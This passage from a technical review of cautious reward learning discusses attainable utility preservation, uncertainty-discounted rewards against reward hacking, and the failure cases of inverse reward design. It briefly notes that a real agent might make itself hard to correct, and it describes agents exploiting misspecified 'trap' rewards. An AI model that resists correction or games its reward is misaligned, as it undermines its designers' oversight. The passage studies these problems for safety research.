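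The agent is therefore less careful when it expects a longer wait. As p approaches zero, p/(1 − p) also shrinks to zero, but Turner and colleagues write the opposite, that λ grows without limit. Their theorem is consistent with the example, since an agent that never expects to learn the true reward can do no better than maximise the average one.

To test whether the game captures what people mean by avoiding side effects, they scored agents that used attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what an agent can achieve. On a reward that penalised the side effect, these agents beat ordinary ones by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the world with a person. On the opposite reward, they trailed by only 2 and 20 points. The agents had avoided the side effect but remained almost as able as ordinary agents to cause it later if the designer turned out to want it.

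The designer in this game reveals the entire reward in one message, at a time the agent can't influence. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might keep its options open by making itself hard to correct. They also concede that the range of candidate rewards is hard to specify, which is the same difficulty as choosing the prior in inverse reward design.

### Discounting rewards the agent is unsure of

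Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a cheaper form of caution that needs no list of candidate rewards. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also receives reward estimates from three annotators. With the settings used in most of the experiments, it scores an action by

score = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' estimates. An action worth 10 points with a total deviation of 4 therefore scores 2.

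Singha tested this on grids where a goal gave 10 points, each step subtracted 0.1, and "trap" squares gave 4 points that the true reward didn't include. On a ten-by-ten grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 training runs, and the discounting agent entered them 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer. Both sources of doubt seemed to help. On a smaller grid, visits per run fell from about 16 to 4 when the agent used only its own estimates, to 9 when it used only the annotators', and to nearly zero when it used both.

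However, the agent may have avoided the traps without doing its task. Its true return on the smaller grid settled at −4.0, which is what an agent gets by wandering for the full 40 steps and never reaching the goal. On the larger grid its average reward was 1.23. The remaining trap visits were worth about 11 points per run, and 80 steps subtract 8, so that average leaves no room for the 10 points at the goal. (Singha also gives an observed return of 9.1 on the smaller grid, which would fit an agent that does reach the goal, so the figures conflict.)

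The annotators were also simulated, and one of them was five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement (σ_h) was higher on traps by design. Real annotators may all overlook the same harm, and then σ_h is low where the agent needs a warning.

The formula also has a problem with penalties. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score of an action with a positive value. If the value is negative, dividing moves it towards zero and raises the score. An action worth −10 with a deviation of 4 scores −2, which is better than a certain loss of 6. A robot that only suspected lava was harmful would therefore prefer it to the six squares of dirt. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty would avoid this error.

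### If the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the candidate rewards in the prior, so if the true reward has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

A simple choice of features can accidentally exclude the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that describes terrain by its colour. Suppose lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which a camera records as red and green together. In a weighted sum of colours, the target's reward must equal lava's plus grass's. If lava is worth −50 and grass −3, the target is worth −53, so no candidate reward with those values can make the robot seek the target and avoid the lava.

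The agent may also have no sign that anything is wrong. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only weighted sums. The agent became confident about the reward and still chose badly in new settings. Cautious planning gives little protection against this because it relies on disagreement among the candidate rewards. When the agent was allowed to consider combinations, it did well even though its questions still used weighted sums.

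### If the designer tuned the reward badly

Inverse reward design assumes the designer approved of the behaviour a reward produced in training. This assumption can go badly wrong in the parcel example, where a correct vase penalty sent the robot through the garden. If the designer doesn't notice and keeps the reward, an agent that assumes the designer is competent takes this as evidence that nobody minds the robot going through the garden.

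Suppose the agent initially considers two values for the garden, 0 and 8, equally likely, and the designer could have written a reward for either route. If the garden is worth 0, the long route, which crosses it, has a true return of 11 and the short route 9. If the garden is worth 8, the long route returns only 3. With β = 1, the agent's probability that the garden matters falls from 50 percent to about 0.3 percent. The agent would then cross the garden, as a literal agent would, but it would also be nearly certain that crossing was right. With β = 0.1, the probability falls only to 39 percent, but an agent with such a low β also learns little from a designer who wrote the reward well.

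Bad tuning is common, and most participants in the food-and-water experiment made the same kind of mistake. In the model, however, errors are random and independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list shared biases and tests with real designers as future work.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as separate evidence about the true reward. This made the designer's job easier and improved the results. But a designer who never considers the garden will leave it out of every reward, and the agent will count each omission as further evidence that the garden doesn't matter.

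### If the agent can't detect the harm

An agent can be cautious about lava only if it can tell lava from dirt and grass. In the experiment with the classifier, the raw measurements contained signs that the terrain was new, but the classifier replaced them with one of three familiar labels before the agent evaluated the square. A designer who wants the agent to notice unfamiliar things should therefore let it plan with the raw measurements, or at least add a label for "none of these".

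Some harms don't appear in the measurements. A car without a microphone records the same data whether or not its horn wakes the neighbours, so it can't tell a noisy night from the quiet ones it trained on. Zhang and colleagues' robot has the same limit, because it can only ask about features in its model of the building. If the model includes the wet-floor sign but not people's beliefs about the floor, the robot may ask whether it can move the sign, and a user who doesn't think of the puddle may say yes.
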